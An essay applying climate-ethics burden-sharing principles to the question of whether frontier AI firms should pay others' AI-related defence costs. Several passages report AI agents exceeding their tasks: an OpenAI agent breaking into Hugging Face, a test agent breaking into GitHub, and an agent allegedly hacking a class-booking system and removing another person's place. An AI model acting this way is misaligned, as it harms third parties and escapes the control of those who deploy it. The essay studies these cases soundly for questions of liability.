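# Polluter-pays, beneficiary-pays and ability-to-pay principles applied to frontier AI firms

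## The cost of defending against AI and three ways to divide it

The polluter-pays, beneficiary-pays and ability-to-pay principles are three rules for deciding who should bear the cost of a harm that many parties helped cause. Philosophers call such rules burden-sharing principles. They developed these three mainly in debates about climate change, to decide which countries, companies or people should pay for cutting emissions and for living on a warmer planet. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar question. Criminals use AI models to break into computers and deceive people, models sometimes do damage that nobody asked for, and banks, hospitals, volunteer programmers and governments spend money protecting themselves. Some of them want part of that money to come from frontier AI firms, which develop the most capable models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual examples.

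### Defence costs and who bears them now

Defence costs are what parties other than a model's developer spend to prevent, withstand or repair harm that AI has made more likely. They exclude the developer's spending on its own safeguards. Fraud and break-ins existed before AI, so only the costs of the increase due to AI count, and the size of that increase is hard to estimate.

Cybersecurity is the clearest example of the cost of defending against AI. Most software contains undiscovered flaws, and AI tools find them quickly. Because attackers have many of the same tools as defenders, flaws that could once have waited now need immediate patches. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Grantham-Philips, Chan and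 Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, describe the race to patch as a source of new glitches.

Much of this work falls to people with no budget for it. curl, a free program for moving data across networks, has many billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), describes the AI-written reports of security flaws sent to the project. The early ones were mostly invented, and curl stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026. The later ones were good, which increased the workload because good reports take longer to check. Each takes hours to days, and few come with a fix. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that many open-source projects lack reliable funding for this work, even though they are widely used. Nearly 70% of websites run on one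 such project, the programming language PHP, according to Quintin (2026) in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*. Some of the effort is still useful, because the flaws existed before the AI tools did and repairing them makes software safer.

The standard example in biosecurity is screening DNA orders. A company that makes DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences before filling it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists this screening among the defences against AI-enabled biological attack, along with customer identity checks and vaccine stockpiles. The company first pays for the software and staff time, and can pass the cost on to its customers by raising prices. Governments normally buy the stockpiles. The link to AI is weaker here than in cybersecurity. Several developers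 added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon, but the tests did not show that the models would.

Fraud spreads the cost of defence more thinly. *Who Pays for Cyberwar?* (Blakeley, 2026) describes AI agents that imitate a person's voice and face, call the person's relatives and ask for money. The money a deceived relative sends is the harm itself. The defence cost is the extra check at the bank and the second phone call to confirm. It also includes what people give up, which never appears on an invoice: 19% of British adults, by Blakeley's figure, now avoid some online activities for fear of scams.

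In all three fields, the people under threat currently pay most of the cost. Executives argued about this at a conference in New York in December 2026, according to InternetUA's *Компанії сперечаються, хто має платити за збитки від AI-атак* (2026). The head of Kraft Heinz wanted AI developers to carry more responsibility, but didn't say who should compensate whom. The head of UPS said that companies are also responsible for the data they collect. A Google representative compared holding developers responsible to holding computer makers responsible for crimes people commit with computers. A business cannot currently expect compensation from a developer just because an attacker used the developer's model. One attacker used commercially available models to break into more than a hundred corporate websites, at an estimated cost of a few tens of dollars per successful break-in. Blakeley's opinion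 piece argues that the poorest people, small firms and run-down public services suffer most, since large companies can afford security teams. Its evidence on how the burden is distributed is patchy, but the burden is unlikely to match people's ability to pay.

### The funding gap

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that produced it. For example, a developer sells a customer access to a model, and a hospital that had no part in the sale has to upgrade its network. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks their models create, and that they have limited incentive and ability to invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Nobody else has a strong incentive either. A patch to shared software protects everyone who uses it, whoever paid,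 so each user would rather that another user paid. This leaves a funding gap, with known spending on resilience small relative to the possible scale of the harm.

The sums they list support this, with one possible exception. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a resilience fund of $2 million, and Britain's AI Security Institute offered grants totalling up to £4 million, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. The possible exception is the OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion to a set of causes that includes technical work on AI resilience. It is unclear how much of this will go to resilience, but if most of it did, the gap between funding for defence and investment in AI would be much smaller. Total AI investment is a rough yardstick in any case. The cost of adequate defence would be a better one, but Bengio and colleagues found little evidence even on which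 measures work.

Software makers already do some of the work. In a pilot described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. The larger AI companies have also asked for more effort from everyone in an open letter, covered in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence treated as a leadership priority* (Constantin, 2026). *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security* (Martin, 2026) accepts that many of these companies' leaders act in good faith, but objects to firms that quickly create a problem and then write letters calling on governments and the security industry to fix it. The same objection applies to talk of "resilience", which, as *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues,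 2026) acknowledges, can pass responsibility down to people who must then "adjust" to a technology they did not choose.

Outsiders bear this cost, but that alone does not show that developers ought to pay it. Carmakers do not pay for police to chase getaway cars, and few people think they should. Concluding that developers owe the cost requires a moral principle, as do proposals to tax AI firms, such as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

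### Frontier firms are not the only source

Frontier firms mostly keep their best models on their own computers and sell access, so they can watch for misuse, cut off a customer and tighten a safeguard after release. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this, because anyone can download the model's trained parameters and run them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Users can also strip out the safeguards far more easily. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent tests. A bank would therefore still need most of its new defences even if every frontier firm stopped selling access.

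Foreign developers pose a different problem because the government that wants to collect the money may have no power over them. American and European treasuries face both problems with the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish some of the strongest open-weight models. OpenAI also released two open-weight models in August 2025, and it is a foreign developer to anyone outside the United States.

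When it is clear which firm's model caused the harm, that firm can be billed. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agent was responsible. Porcaro (2026) discusses the case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* and asks who should pay when models go wrong. Ordinary defence spending is harder to assign, because a hospital that patches its network protects it against every attacker, whichever model the attacker might use.

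### The three principles

Under the polluter pays principle, which entered international policy through the OECD in the 1970s, those who contributed to a harm should bear its costs in proportion to their contribution. Under the beneficiary pays principle, those who gained from the activity that caused the harm should bear its costs, up to the amount they gained. Many versions apply only to unjust gains. Under the ability to pay principle, those with the most resources should bear the costs, regardless of who caused the harm.

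The same party usually qualifies under more than one of these principles, which makes it hard to see how much they differ. Suppose a woman of modest means fells the trees on a slope above a shared lane to sell the timber, but it is rotten and she earns nothing. That winter, mud slides onto the lane, and clearing it will cost £9,000. The neighbour opposite now has a sea view, which has added £4,000 to the value of his house. A third house belongs to a millionaire who moved in last week. Under the polluter-pays principle, the woman owes £9,000. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, the neighbour with the view owes at most £4,000, which leaves £5,000 without a payer, and on stricter versions he owes nothing unless the felling was unjust. Under the ability-to-pay principle, the millionaire pays most or all of the £9,000 despite having had no part in the felling.

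Mintz-Woo, in *Compensation Duties*, follows the usual practice of calling the polluter pays and beneficiary pays principles backward-looking, because they depend on past events, and the ability to pay principle forward-looking, because it depends only on who can best cover the cost. But Heyward (2021), in *Is the beneficiary pays principle essential in climate justice?*, notes that some people read "polluter pays" as purely forward-looking, and so prefers the name "contribution to problem principle". Heyward also points out that a principle can be used to decide who has to pay or, separately, how much each payer owes. One could make the tree-feller pay because she caused the slide, but set her bill by what she can afford.

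### Acting, paying and the reasons for a charge

Heyward observes that responsibility to act and responsibility to bear the cost can fall on different parties. Stenberg and the other curl developers are best placed to judge whether a report about curl describes a real danger, but that does not mean they should fund the work. Conversely, a frontier firm could owe money for defences that it would be the wrong organisation to run.

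A charge may also be justified because it changes behaviour or because it is fair. Several American senators gave the behavioural reason in October 2026, when they proposed civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. They argued that liability would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The argument that developers should pay because they caused the problem is about fairness.

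The fairness and incentive arguments for a charge do not always apply together. Charging a developer for model weights it published last year cannot undo the release, though it may make other developers more careful. Fairness could still require the developer to pay. A charge on risky releases might also make firms more careful even if none had done anything wrong, and that effect hardly depends on whether the money reaches the defenders. Mintz-Woo defends a climate charge partly on such grounds, arguing that emitting is wrong only when the emitter does not pay for the effects.

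Climate policy also distinguishes three kinds of spending. Mitigation reduces the cause of the harm, adaptation protects people from it, and compensation pays those it hurts anyway. For AI, mitigation means safeguards on the model, such as training it to refuse to help with cyberattacks. Adaptation means defence spending, such as patching a hospital's network, and here it also includes rebuilding the network after a break-in. Compensation means payments to victims, such as patients who suffered while the network was down.

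Heyward treats the three as one climate burden, whereas Mintz-Woo sees the standard principles' failure to distinguish them as a weakness. There is good reason to distinguish them for AI, because a frontier firm that has spent heavily on safeguards can argue that it has already reduced the need for defence. Its fair share of the cost might have to reflect that. The comparison with climate breaks down in one respect, because AI models, unlike carbon dioxide, are also tools of defence. Bengio and colleagues mention Big Sleep, a Google agent that reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting a software flaw in 2025.

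### Two claims about what a firm owes

"Frontier firms should pay" can mean two things. Suppose, in an invented example, adequate defence costs 100 and five developers have contributed equally to the need for it. A government can collect from only two of them, both domestic frontier firms. Of the other three, two are abroad and one has published its weights and gone out of business.

The modest claim is that each of the two frontier firms should pay its own share of 20, even if the other three developers pay nothing. This raises 40. Critics may object that it is unfair to charge two contributors while three go free. The stronger claim is that the two firms should also cover the unpaid shares, which are those owed by developers who cannot or will not pay. Each firm would then owe 50, and the defence would be fully funded. A principle that supports the modest claim need not support the stronger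 one, since a firm's contribution to the harm explains why it owes 20 but does not, so far, explain why it should pay the other 30.

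## The polluter pays principle and its conditions

The polluter pays principle is the most natural basis for the modest claim that each frontier firm should pay its own share of the defence bill. Its reach depends on what a contributor must have known and been able to control before it owes anything. Climate philosophers have argued about these conditions for decades. AI firms are in some ways an easier case than the hardest ones in that debate, which involve factories that burned coal before anyone understood its effect on the climate.

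### From prices to responsibility

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommended the principle to its members in May 1972 and again in November 1974, partly out of concern about trade. If a government made its factories install filters and then paid for them, its exporters would have an advantage over foreign rivals who had bought their own. Under the OECD rule, factories generally had to pay without subsidies, so that the price of steel or paper would include the cost of keeping the river clean. Shue's *Global environment and international inequality* (1999) describes the rule as "entirely forward-looking", because it concerns only what future prices include. Mintz-Woo reads the 1974 text more broadly, as covering compensation too. On either reading, a government could adopt the rule without believing that any factory owner had wronged anyone.

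Parents teach children to clean up their own mess, partly so that they make fewer messes and partly because it is unfair to leave the work to somebody else. Shue derives a stronger principle for countries from the second reason. If a party has taken unfair advantage of others by imposing costs on them without their consent, those others may demand that it carry extra burdens in future, at least as large as the advantage it took. This measure is a little odd because the advantage can be smaller than the damage. A developer that earned 10 from a model that cost hospitals 50 would owe at least 10. Yet elsewhere in the same article Shue holds polluters responsible for the damage they have done, which would be 50 and is the measure the proportional rule uses.

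Neumayer (2000), in *In Defence of Historical Accountability for Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, cites the OECD principle in support of a precise way to count what each country owes. Country *i* has a historical emission debt of

$$HED_i = \sum_{j=s}^{e}\left(y_i(j) - \frac{Pop_i(j)}{Pop_w(j)}\,y_w(j)\right)$$

Here *s* and *e* are the first and last years of the account, and *y* is the part of year *j*'s emissions still in the air at the end of year *e*, for the country (*i*) or the world (*w*). The fraction is the country's share of world population in year *j*. A country with a steady 5% of the world's people and 20% of the emissions still in the air has a debt equal to 15% of those emissions. Countries that emitted less than their equal share are creditors, and the debts and credits sum to zero.

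Under this method, a country owes only for emissions above its allowance, because the atmosphere can absorb some carbon dioxide and everyone has an equal claim to that capacity. Nobody has worked out a comparable allowance for AI, and it is hard to see what it would be. A developer has no obvious entitlement to make hospitals somewhat less safe without owing anything, so its share would have to be based on its whole contribution to the risk.

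*Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (Caney 2005) distinguishes a micro-version of the principle from a macro-version. In the micro-version, one polluter pays for the damage that its own act caused. In the macro-version, several polluters together cause damage and split the cost in proportion to what each contributed, even though nobody can trace a particular harm to a particular polluter. Climate change needs the macro-version, but Caney notes that the European Union's 2004 directive on environmental damage accepts only the micro-version.

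The micro-version covers OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, because the agent responsible is known to be OpenAI's. Only the macro-version covers a hospital's spending on patching its network against attackers in general, because that cost can't be traced to a particular developer. A legislature that copied the European directive could make a developer pay for the break-in but not for the patching, and most defence costs resemble the hospital's.

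### The argument and its two versions

Applied to an AI developer, the argument runs as follows:

1. The developer contributed to a harm, or to the need to defend against it.
2. Its contribution meets whatever condition of responsibility the principle contains.
3. Anyone who contributes to a shared cost in a way that meets that condition owes a share of the cost, in proportion to the contribution.
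4. So the developer owes a proportionate share.

The rest of this section assumes premise 1, though it is a large question whether releasing a capable model is a contribution at all. Philosophers who accept premise 3 still disagree about what condition premise 2 should contain.

On the strict version, contributing to the harm is enough. The fault version also requires that the contributor knew or should have known of the danger and could have acted otherwise. Vanderheiden's *Globalizing Responsibility for Climate Change* (2011) uses the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's form of the fault version, which requires that the person's conduct made a substantial causal contribution to the harm, that the conduct was faulty, and that the faulty part of it led to the harm.

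The last of these conditions would let some careless developers off. Suppose a firm skips the tests that would show whether its model can help make a biological weapon, and criminals then use the model to write fraudulent emails. The firm is at fault for skipping the tests, but that failure did not contribute to the fraud, so under the fault version of the principle the firm owes nothing for the fraud.

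Shue defends the strict version on grounds of equality. He argues that someone who breaks something, even by accident, and expects another person to clean it up makes that person a servant. Butt (2016), in *Historical Emissions*, adds that the cost already exists and somebody must bear it. Excusing the person who caused it leaves it with the victim or passes it to a third party, neither of whom caused it.

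An example from Judith Jarvis Thomson, which Butt repeats, counts against the strict version of the principle. A man comes home and flips a light switch, as he does every evening. Through a series of coincidences nobody could have predicted, this causes a small lightning flash next door that burns his neighbour. The strict version implies that the man owes the medical bills. Butt rejects that conclusion, as most people would.

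The law in many countries compromises by applying a fault rule to most accidents but making a company that blasts rock with explosives pay for the damage even if it took every care, because it chose an unusually dangerous business. Porcaro's proposal to treat advanced AI as "ultrahazardous" uses the American legal term for such activities. The compromise avoids the light-switch problem because the company must have known that its activity was dangerous, even though it need not have been careless.

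Poverty is a separate worry, and Caney's treatment of it helps in thinking about start-ups. A desperately poor polluter perhaps should not have to pay. But if it later becomes rich, for reasons unconnected with the pollution, most people would expect it to pay then, so poverty seems only to have postponed the debt. A young developer with no revenue could ask to defer payment on the same terms.

### Polluters who no longer exist

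Much of the carbon dioxide in the air came from people who have died and can't pay for it. Shue and Neumayer answer that people in industrial countries should pay because they still enjoy the wealth that those emissions made possible. Caney objects that this replaces the polluter pays principle with a different one, since a person can benefit from pollution without having polluted.

Another solution is to make living polluters pay for the dead ones' pollution as well as their own. This is attractive because no innocent party pays, but Caney rejects it as "alien to the spirit of the principle", since the living would pay more than their due. His objection also applies to AI. Of the five developers in the earlier example, one had published its weights and gone out of business. The two frontier firms did not release that model, so a government cannot justify adding the defunct firm's 20 to their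 bills by the polluter pays principle alone and would need another principle to support the charge.

The best reply to the dead-polluters objection treats the polluter as a lasting body. Britain, for example, produced emissions in the Victorian era and still exists. Caney points out that the same reasoning covers a long-lived corporation whose original managers have died, but he finds the reply unattractive because the people who end up paying never voted for the old policies and might have hated them. Page (2011), in *Climatic Justice and the Fair Distribution of Atmospheric Burdens*, adds that wars, secessions and revolutions have redrawn so many states since 1750 that some of those responsible for past emissions no longer exist.

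Holding a group liable for what it did under earlier members is much easier to justify for companies than for countries. Most people are born into their citizenship, but shareholders choose to buy shares and can look into a company's past first. If a firm owes money for a model it released three years ago, an investor who joined last year has little ground for complaint. Most frontier firms are also so young that the problem hardly arises, and many are still run by the people who approved their early releases.

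The polluter pays principle may become harder to apply as time passes, because companies merge, sell their assets and go bankrupt far more easily than countries disappear. An owner who expects a large bill also has a reason to make one of these things happen. Neumayer mentions Swiss banks and German companies that were pressed to pay for wrongs their predecessors had committed decades earlier. He thinks they could have won in court but gave in to moral and political pressure. Such pressure is an unreliable way to fund hospital security. A government worried that developers will disappear would do better to collect some money when a model is released, while the firm still exists.

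### People who would not otherwise have existed

The non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, is a stranger objection. Who is born depends on exactly when their parents conceive. Something as large as industrialisation changes who meets whom and when, so after some generations everyone alive is someone who would not have existed without it. These people can't complain that industrialisation left them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If a polluter owes compensation only to people it has made worse off, it seems to owe them nothing.

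As Caney reports, Parfit thought such a policy could be bad without being worse for anybody in particular. That view allows us to criticize the policy but leaves it unclear whom the polluter must pay. A better reply drops the comparison with a world in which the victim does not exist. A woman who breathes poisonous fumes from an old factory has a claim to clean air now, and the fumes violate it, even if her parents met because of the factory. This reply means giving up the tidy definition of harm as making someone worse off, but that seems worthwhile. Another option is to count the harm to lasting groups, since Bangladesh would have existed without the Industrial Revolution even if none of today's Bangladeshis would.

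Parfit's non-identity problem barely arises for AI. The hospitals, banks and volunteer programmers who now have to defend themselves against AI models mostly existed before the models did, and the burden arrived within months or a few years of release, so they can complain that they are worse off than before. A start-up that exists only because of AI models, and has to defend itself against other AI models, comes closest to the problem, but even its owners were alive beforehand. The problem would fully arise only for very long-lasting damage, such as an engineered disease that was still circulating in a century.

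### Excusable ignorance

Ignorance is the objection that has most limited the principle in climate ethics. Butt quotes the standard formulation from Bell's *Global Climate Justice, Historical Emissions and Excusable Ignorance* (2011), which holds that someone who is excusably ignorant of the consequences of an action should not be liable for their costs. Many philosophers date the end of this excuse to about 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report, but others have suggested dates from 1840 to 1995. The choice matters because polluters are not held liable for anything emitted before the chosen date.

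Shue replies that the objection confuses punishment with responsibility. It would be unfair to punish a factory owner who could not have known, for instance by demanding triple damages, but fair to make the owner pay for the actual damage. Neumayer similarly denies that his account involves blame. Caney is unpersuaded, and asks why it is all right to send the ignorant a large bill if it is wrong to punish them. He thinks Shue considers only the people who need protection, not those who have to pay for it.

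The answer to Caney's question is that punishment creates a new burden, whereas charging someone for damage shifts an existing one. If it isn't shifted, it stays with someone who is at least as innocent. But Caney is right that this doesn't settle who should bear it, and the light-switch case shows that the person who caused the damage is not always the obvious choice.

Alexa Zellentin, whose 2014 article Butt discusses, gives two replies to the objection. She argues first that early industrialists' ignorance was not wholly innocent, because they had at least some indication that they were starting something they could not fully control, with effects they could not foresee. Her second argument, which comes close to the strict version, is that someone who infringes another person's rights can owe a remedy without being to blame.

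Butt's own reply is to grant that the early emitters didn't know about the harm, but to argue that they would have kept emitting even if they had known. Suppose a company makes a pesticide with either of two equally priced ingredients, X and Y. It learns that X makes people ill but keeps using it. Y has passed extensive tests, but later turns out to be just as harmful. Although the company didn't know about Y, it can hardly tell Y's victims that it would have stopped if it had known, because it knew about X and didn't stop. Butt thinks this is enough to make the company compensate Y's victims, though not enough to punish it.

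Butt thinks the industrial powers were in the same position as the pesticide company. They treated their colonies brutally, so they were unlikely to have given up coal for the sake of the colonies' descendants, and emissions kept rising after the science was clear. Mintz-Woo reports the rebuttal that people's conduct after 1990 does not show what their great-grandparents would have done with the same knowledge. A country that already runs on coal finds it much harder to stop than one that is choosing whether to start. Butt concedes part of this, and also mentions a case where knowledge did change behaviour. After scientists showed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed to restrict them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Butt's test is therefore more convincing for the pesticide company, whose conduct with X is on record, than for a whole civilisation.

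Even philosophers who accept ignorance as an excuse may not excuse the polluter completely. García-Portela (2020) argues that historical polluters can still owe symbolic reparation. This may matter to the victims, but it doesn't fix practical problems such as an insecure network.

### What AI firms knew

Unlike early industrial polluters, AI firms knew early on that their products could cause harm. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full version because it feared malicious use. Developers now commonly publish test reports with their models, describing among other things how much the model could help an attacker. Several firms added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, which shows that they knew of that danger.

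The plainest evidence on cybersecurity is OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which more than 100 companies signed in August 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The signatories predicted that within months "AI-enabled cyber attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated", and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. The letter followed several security breaches involving advanced models, including the July attack on Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*, 2026). Hugging Face also signed the letter (Engadget, *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter*).

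The letter shows that the frontier firms that signed it expected more capable models to lead to more attacks, at a time when they were building such models. However, the signatories attribute the danger to "models around the world" rather than to their own, and many of them do not develop frontier models. DW lists the software company SAP and the telephone company Deutsche Telekom among the signatories. The letter also dates from August 2026, so it cannot prove what anyone knew in 2023.

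That is probably all the knowledge the fault version requires. Legal Planet's *Responsibility for Historic Harm* (2018) explains that negligence depends on whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the risk, not on whether the defendant did. A developer need not have foreseen which hospital would suffer, or when. Because the letter is public, it weakens the excuse for every developer, including those that didn't sign. A foreign developer or a publisher of open weights that releases a strong model in 2027 can't plausibly claim that nobody could have known. On the knowledge condition, at least, the polluter pays principle gives no reason to single out the frontier firms.

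Some harms may still have been hard to foresee. A reasonable developer in 2022 might not have predicted the invented bug reports that took up so many hours of curl volunteers' time. Under the strict version of the principle, the developers owe something for those hours anyway. Under the fault version, they may owe nothing for the early hours, but they cannot plead ignorance about those lost after the maintainers complained publicly. The result of Butt's test would depend on what each developer did once it heard the complaints.

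Even if a firm cannot plead ignorance, Feinberg's conditions also require faulty conduct, and a firm may do nothing wrong by selling a product, such as a kitchen knife, that it knows some buyers will misuse. A frontier firm would argue that it tested its model, trained it to refuse dangerous requests, watched for misuse, and released something whose benefits outweigh its dangers. If all of that is true, the firm was not negligent and owes nothing under the fault version of the principle. Only careless developers would have to pay, even if careful ones had also left large costs to other people.

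This strange result suggests that the fault version is the wrong one for AI defence costs. Requiring fault was appealing mostly because of cases like the light switch, where the person who caused the harm had no warning and no chance to plan for it. A frontier firm has warning and can plan by estimating the costs its model will create for others, adding them to its prices, and holding back the release if nobody will pay that much. Charging such a firm is not harsh in the way that worried Caney, even if it behaved impeccably. The sensible condition is therefore knowing contribution, which is roughly the rule for companies that use explosives.

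The firm must also have had some control over what it did. Page, following the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, requires the ability to choose one's conduct and to control it in line with that choice. The developer of an open-weight model was free to decide whether to publish it and knew that publishing meant giving up control over the model, so its later lack of control is a poor excuse. Even if a competitor would have released something similar a few months later, as some firms may argue, the developer still had a choice. The prospect of a similar release may, however, affect how much difference the developer's own release made.

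### Whether a warning reduces what a firm owes

The signatories of the August letter could argue that they acted as responsible companies should by warning people of a danger while there was still time to prepare. It would be perverse for that warning to count only against them.

A warning can reduce what a firm owes by reducing the damage. Suppose defence and repair would have cost 100, but an early warning lets hospitals fix their worst weaknesses cheaply and brings the total down to 80. A firm responsible for a fifth of the problem now owes 16 instead of 20, under both the strict and fault versions of the principle. It is doubtful that the August letter reduced costs much, at least in Europe. Constantin points out that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act was about to make much of what the signatories asked for compulsory, including a duty from 11 September to report vulnerabilities within 24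 hours.

A warning can sometimes shift responsibility to the people who receive it. A man who buys a ladder, reads the label about the top step and stands on it anyway is mainly responsible if he falls. But he chose to buy the ladder, and he could have avoided the danger without spending anything by standing one step lower. A hospital did not choose to have attackers equipped with AI models, and it can avoid the danger only by paying the defence cost. Telling the hospital to pay doesn't explain why it should, just as a factory doesn't meet its responsibility to the town downstream by advising everyone to buy water filters. Such advice closely resembles Shue's example of someone who breaks a thing and asks another person to clean it up.

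The developers' share should fall, however, if a hospital ignores a clear warning for two years and leaves a known flaw open when the repair was cheap and it had the staff. The hospital is then partly responsible for the eventual damage. The companies acknowledge that many defenders aren't in that position, since they ask governments to start with essential services that lack the staff or budget to act.

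The fault version can discourage firms from publishing warnings. If a published warning is the best proof that a firm knew of a danger, its lawyers will advise it to publish less, and the public will be less safe. The negligence standard largely solves this problem, because a firm gains little by staying silent if it is liable for what it should have known. The strict version solves it completely, because liability doesn't depend on what the firm knew. A court could also treat silence as an additional fault, so that a firm that warned the public would still owe its share but would be better off than one that didn't.

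Money and work should reduce that share. The signatories call on frontier AI companies to provide "significant funding", training and hands-on support, especially to under-resourced defenders of critical infrastructure. A firm that pays for a hospital's new defences has covered part of the cost, so its share should fall by the amount it spent. Discounted access to its own models should count for less than the list price, since the firm may gain a customer. The letter contains no sums or deadlines, so signing it does not by itself earn a deduction.

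## Whether an AI developer counts as a polluter

The polluter pays principle applies only to parties that contributed to a harm. A coal-fired power station clearly contributes to climate change, since its carbon dioxide stays in the air and warms the planet. An AI developer's contribution is less clear, because the same model can help attackers and defenders, and because someone else usually decides to attack. The answer also depends on whether the cost comes from a firm's own agent breaking into a company's network, a customer using the firm's model to commit a crime, or a hospital strengthening its network against attacks that have not happened yet.

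### Harm by a firm's own agent

The comparison with pollution works best when a firm's own agent does the damage without a criminal directing it, as OpenAI's did when it broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI built the agent, gave it a task and did not watch it closely enough, much as a factory might neglect its own boiler.

In *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, Martin proposes that whoever owns an agent should answer for what it does, even if the owner didn't intend it. He compares the owner to the parents of a badly behaved small child, and to a military commander, who is as responsible for sending robots into a building full of civilians as for bombing it. When Russia's NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 spread to the shipping company Maersk and a chocolate factory in Tasmania, western governments blamed Russia, although nobody thought Russia had meant to hit them. In September 2026, Martin asked the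 AI companies to set out a realistic system of legal accountability for agents in their next open letter.

Martin also thinks the agents did almost no harm in the three incidents that prompted his rule, all of which happened during safety tests, so there would be little to pay for. But a company that finds an intruder in its network has to work out what the intruder touched and change its passwords, even if nothing is missing. The hours this takes are a defence cost that the agent's owner clearly owes, though the amount may be small.

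The owner is harder to identify. Britain's AI Security Institute ran one of the three tests with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and its agent broke into GitHub. The institute accepted responsibility, and Martin agrees that the operation was the institute's. By the same rule, customers would be responsible for most agents, because they run most of them. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that 17,000 people controlled the agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with an average of nearly ninety each.

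Martin's comparison with parents is hard to apply here because parents usually both raise and supervise a child, whereas a developer trains an agent and a customer supervises it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody who had a place. The user chose the goal but not the method, and had little reason to expect it. Developers have exclusive control over a model's design, as the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) stresses, so it seems fair for the developer to pay for most of the damage. If the user had told the agent to get a place by any means, the user should pay for most of it.

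Sometimes the developer should owe nothing. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly retrains a copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient then gets a wrong diagnosis, the university may be liable, but the original developer should not be unless it had reason to expect carelessness.

### Crimes committed by customers

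When a fraudster uses a model to write convincing emails, the fraudster does the harm. Whether the developer also contributes depends on whether it does harm, enables it or fails to prevent it. A farmer who drives a bull into a neighbour's garden does harm. If he leaves a gate open and someone else's bull walks through, he enables harm. If he merely sees the bull coming and doesn't shout, he fails to prevent it.

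Barry and Øverland, in *Responding to Global Poverty*, treat enabling harm as a way of contributing to it. They say that a rich country that sells arms to a brutal regime contributes to the regime's terror, and that knowingly giving others the means to do harm is a particularly troubling way to contribute. They also distinguish duties based on contribution from duties to assist. If a developer merely failed to prevent fraud, it would owe only the help that any capable bystander owes, and the polluter pays principle would not apply. But a developer whose model writes the fraudster's emails has done more than stand by. It might reply that another firm would have supplied the same model, but Barry and Øverland do not commit to the view that a contributor must have made a difference to whether the harm occurred.

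The arms seller, however, knows its customer, while a developer sells to the public and knows only that some buyers are criminals. Ramakrishnan gives two examples to show why that knowledge cannot always be enough to make the developer responsible. In one, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and steals from a crypto wallet. In the other, a model makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can reach many more computers with malicious software. Few people would make the developer pay for the harm in either case, just as few would make a typing school pay if a graduate used the skill to commit extortion.

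These cases differ from more troubling ones partly in how much the model adds to what criminals already have. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, as well as harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. By this test, a programming tutor adds little because good programming courses are widely available, while a model that plans and carries out a break-in by itself adds a lot.

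It also matters whether the risk is mutual. Most households own kitchen knives and many own cars, so people expose one another to similar risks and share the benefits. This probably explains why knife-makers owe hospitals nothing for stabbings, even though they know stabbings will happen. A hospital doesn't expose AI developers to anything like the danger that their models create for it.

A supplier therefore has a duty to pay for enabling harm when it knows that some buyers will do harm, gives them substantial help that they could not easily get elsewhere, and so exposes others to an unusual, one-sided danger. The case is stronger if the supplier can refuse harmful uses while allowing good ones. Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody can manufacture a gun that works for home defence but not for murder. AI developers can at least try to train a model to help a programmer and refuse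 a thief.

The thief still owes the largest share. If a break-in costs 100 and the developer's help accounts for 30 of it, the developer owes only 30, even if the police never find the thief. Making the developer pay the other 70 requires the stronger claim that contributors must cover unpaid shares.

### Strict liability and its critics

Weil, an American law professor, wants courts to apply strict liability to frontier AI, as they already do to blasting with dynamite, mainly because he thinks they consider too little in negligence cases. If he ran someone over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability if someone tricked its model into operating a huge internet scam. Weil thinks those tests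 may not be good enough, and that developers will hold a model back in such cases if they have to pay for the harm regardless of what tests they ran.

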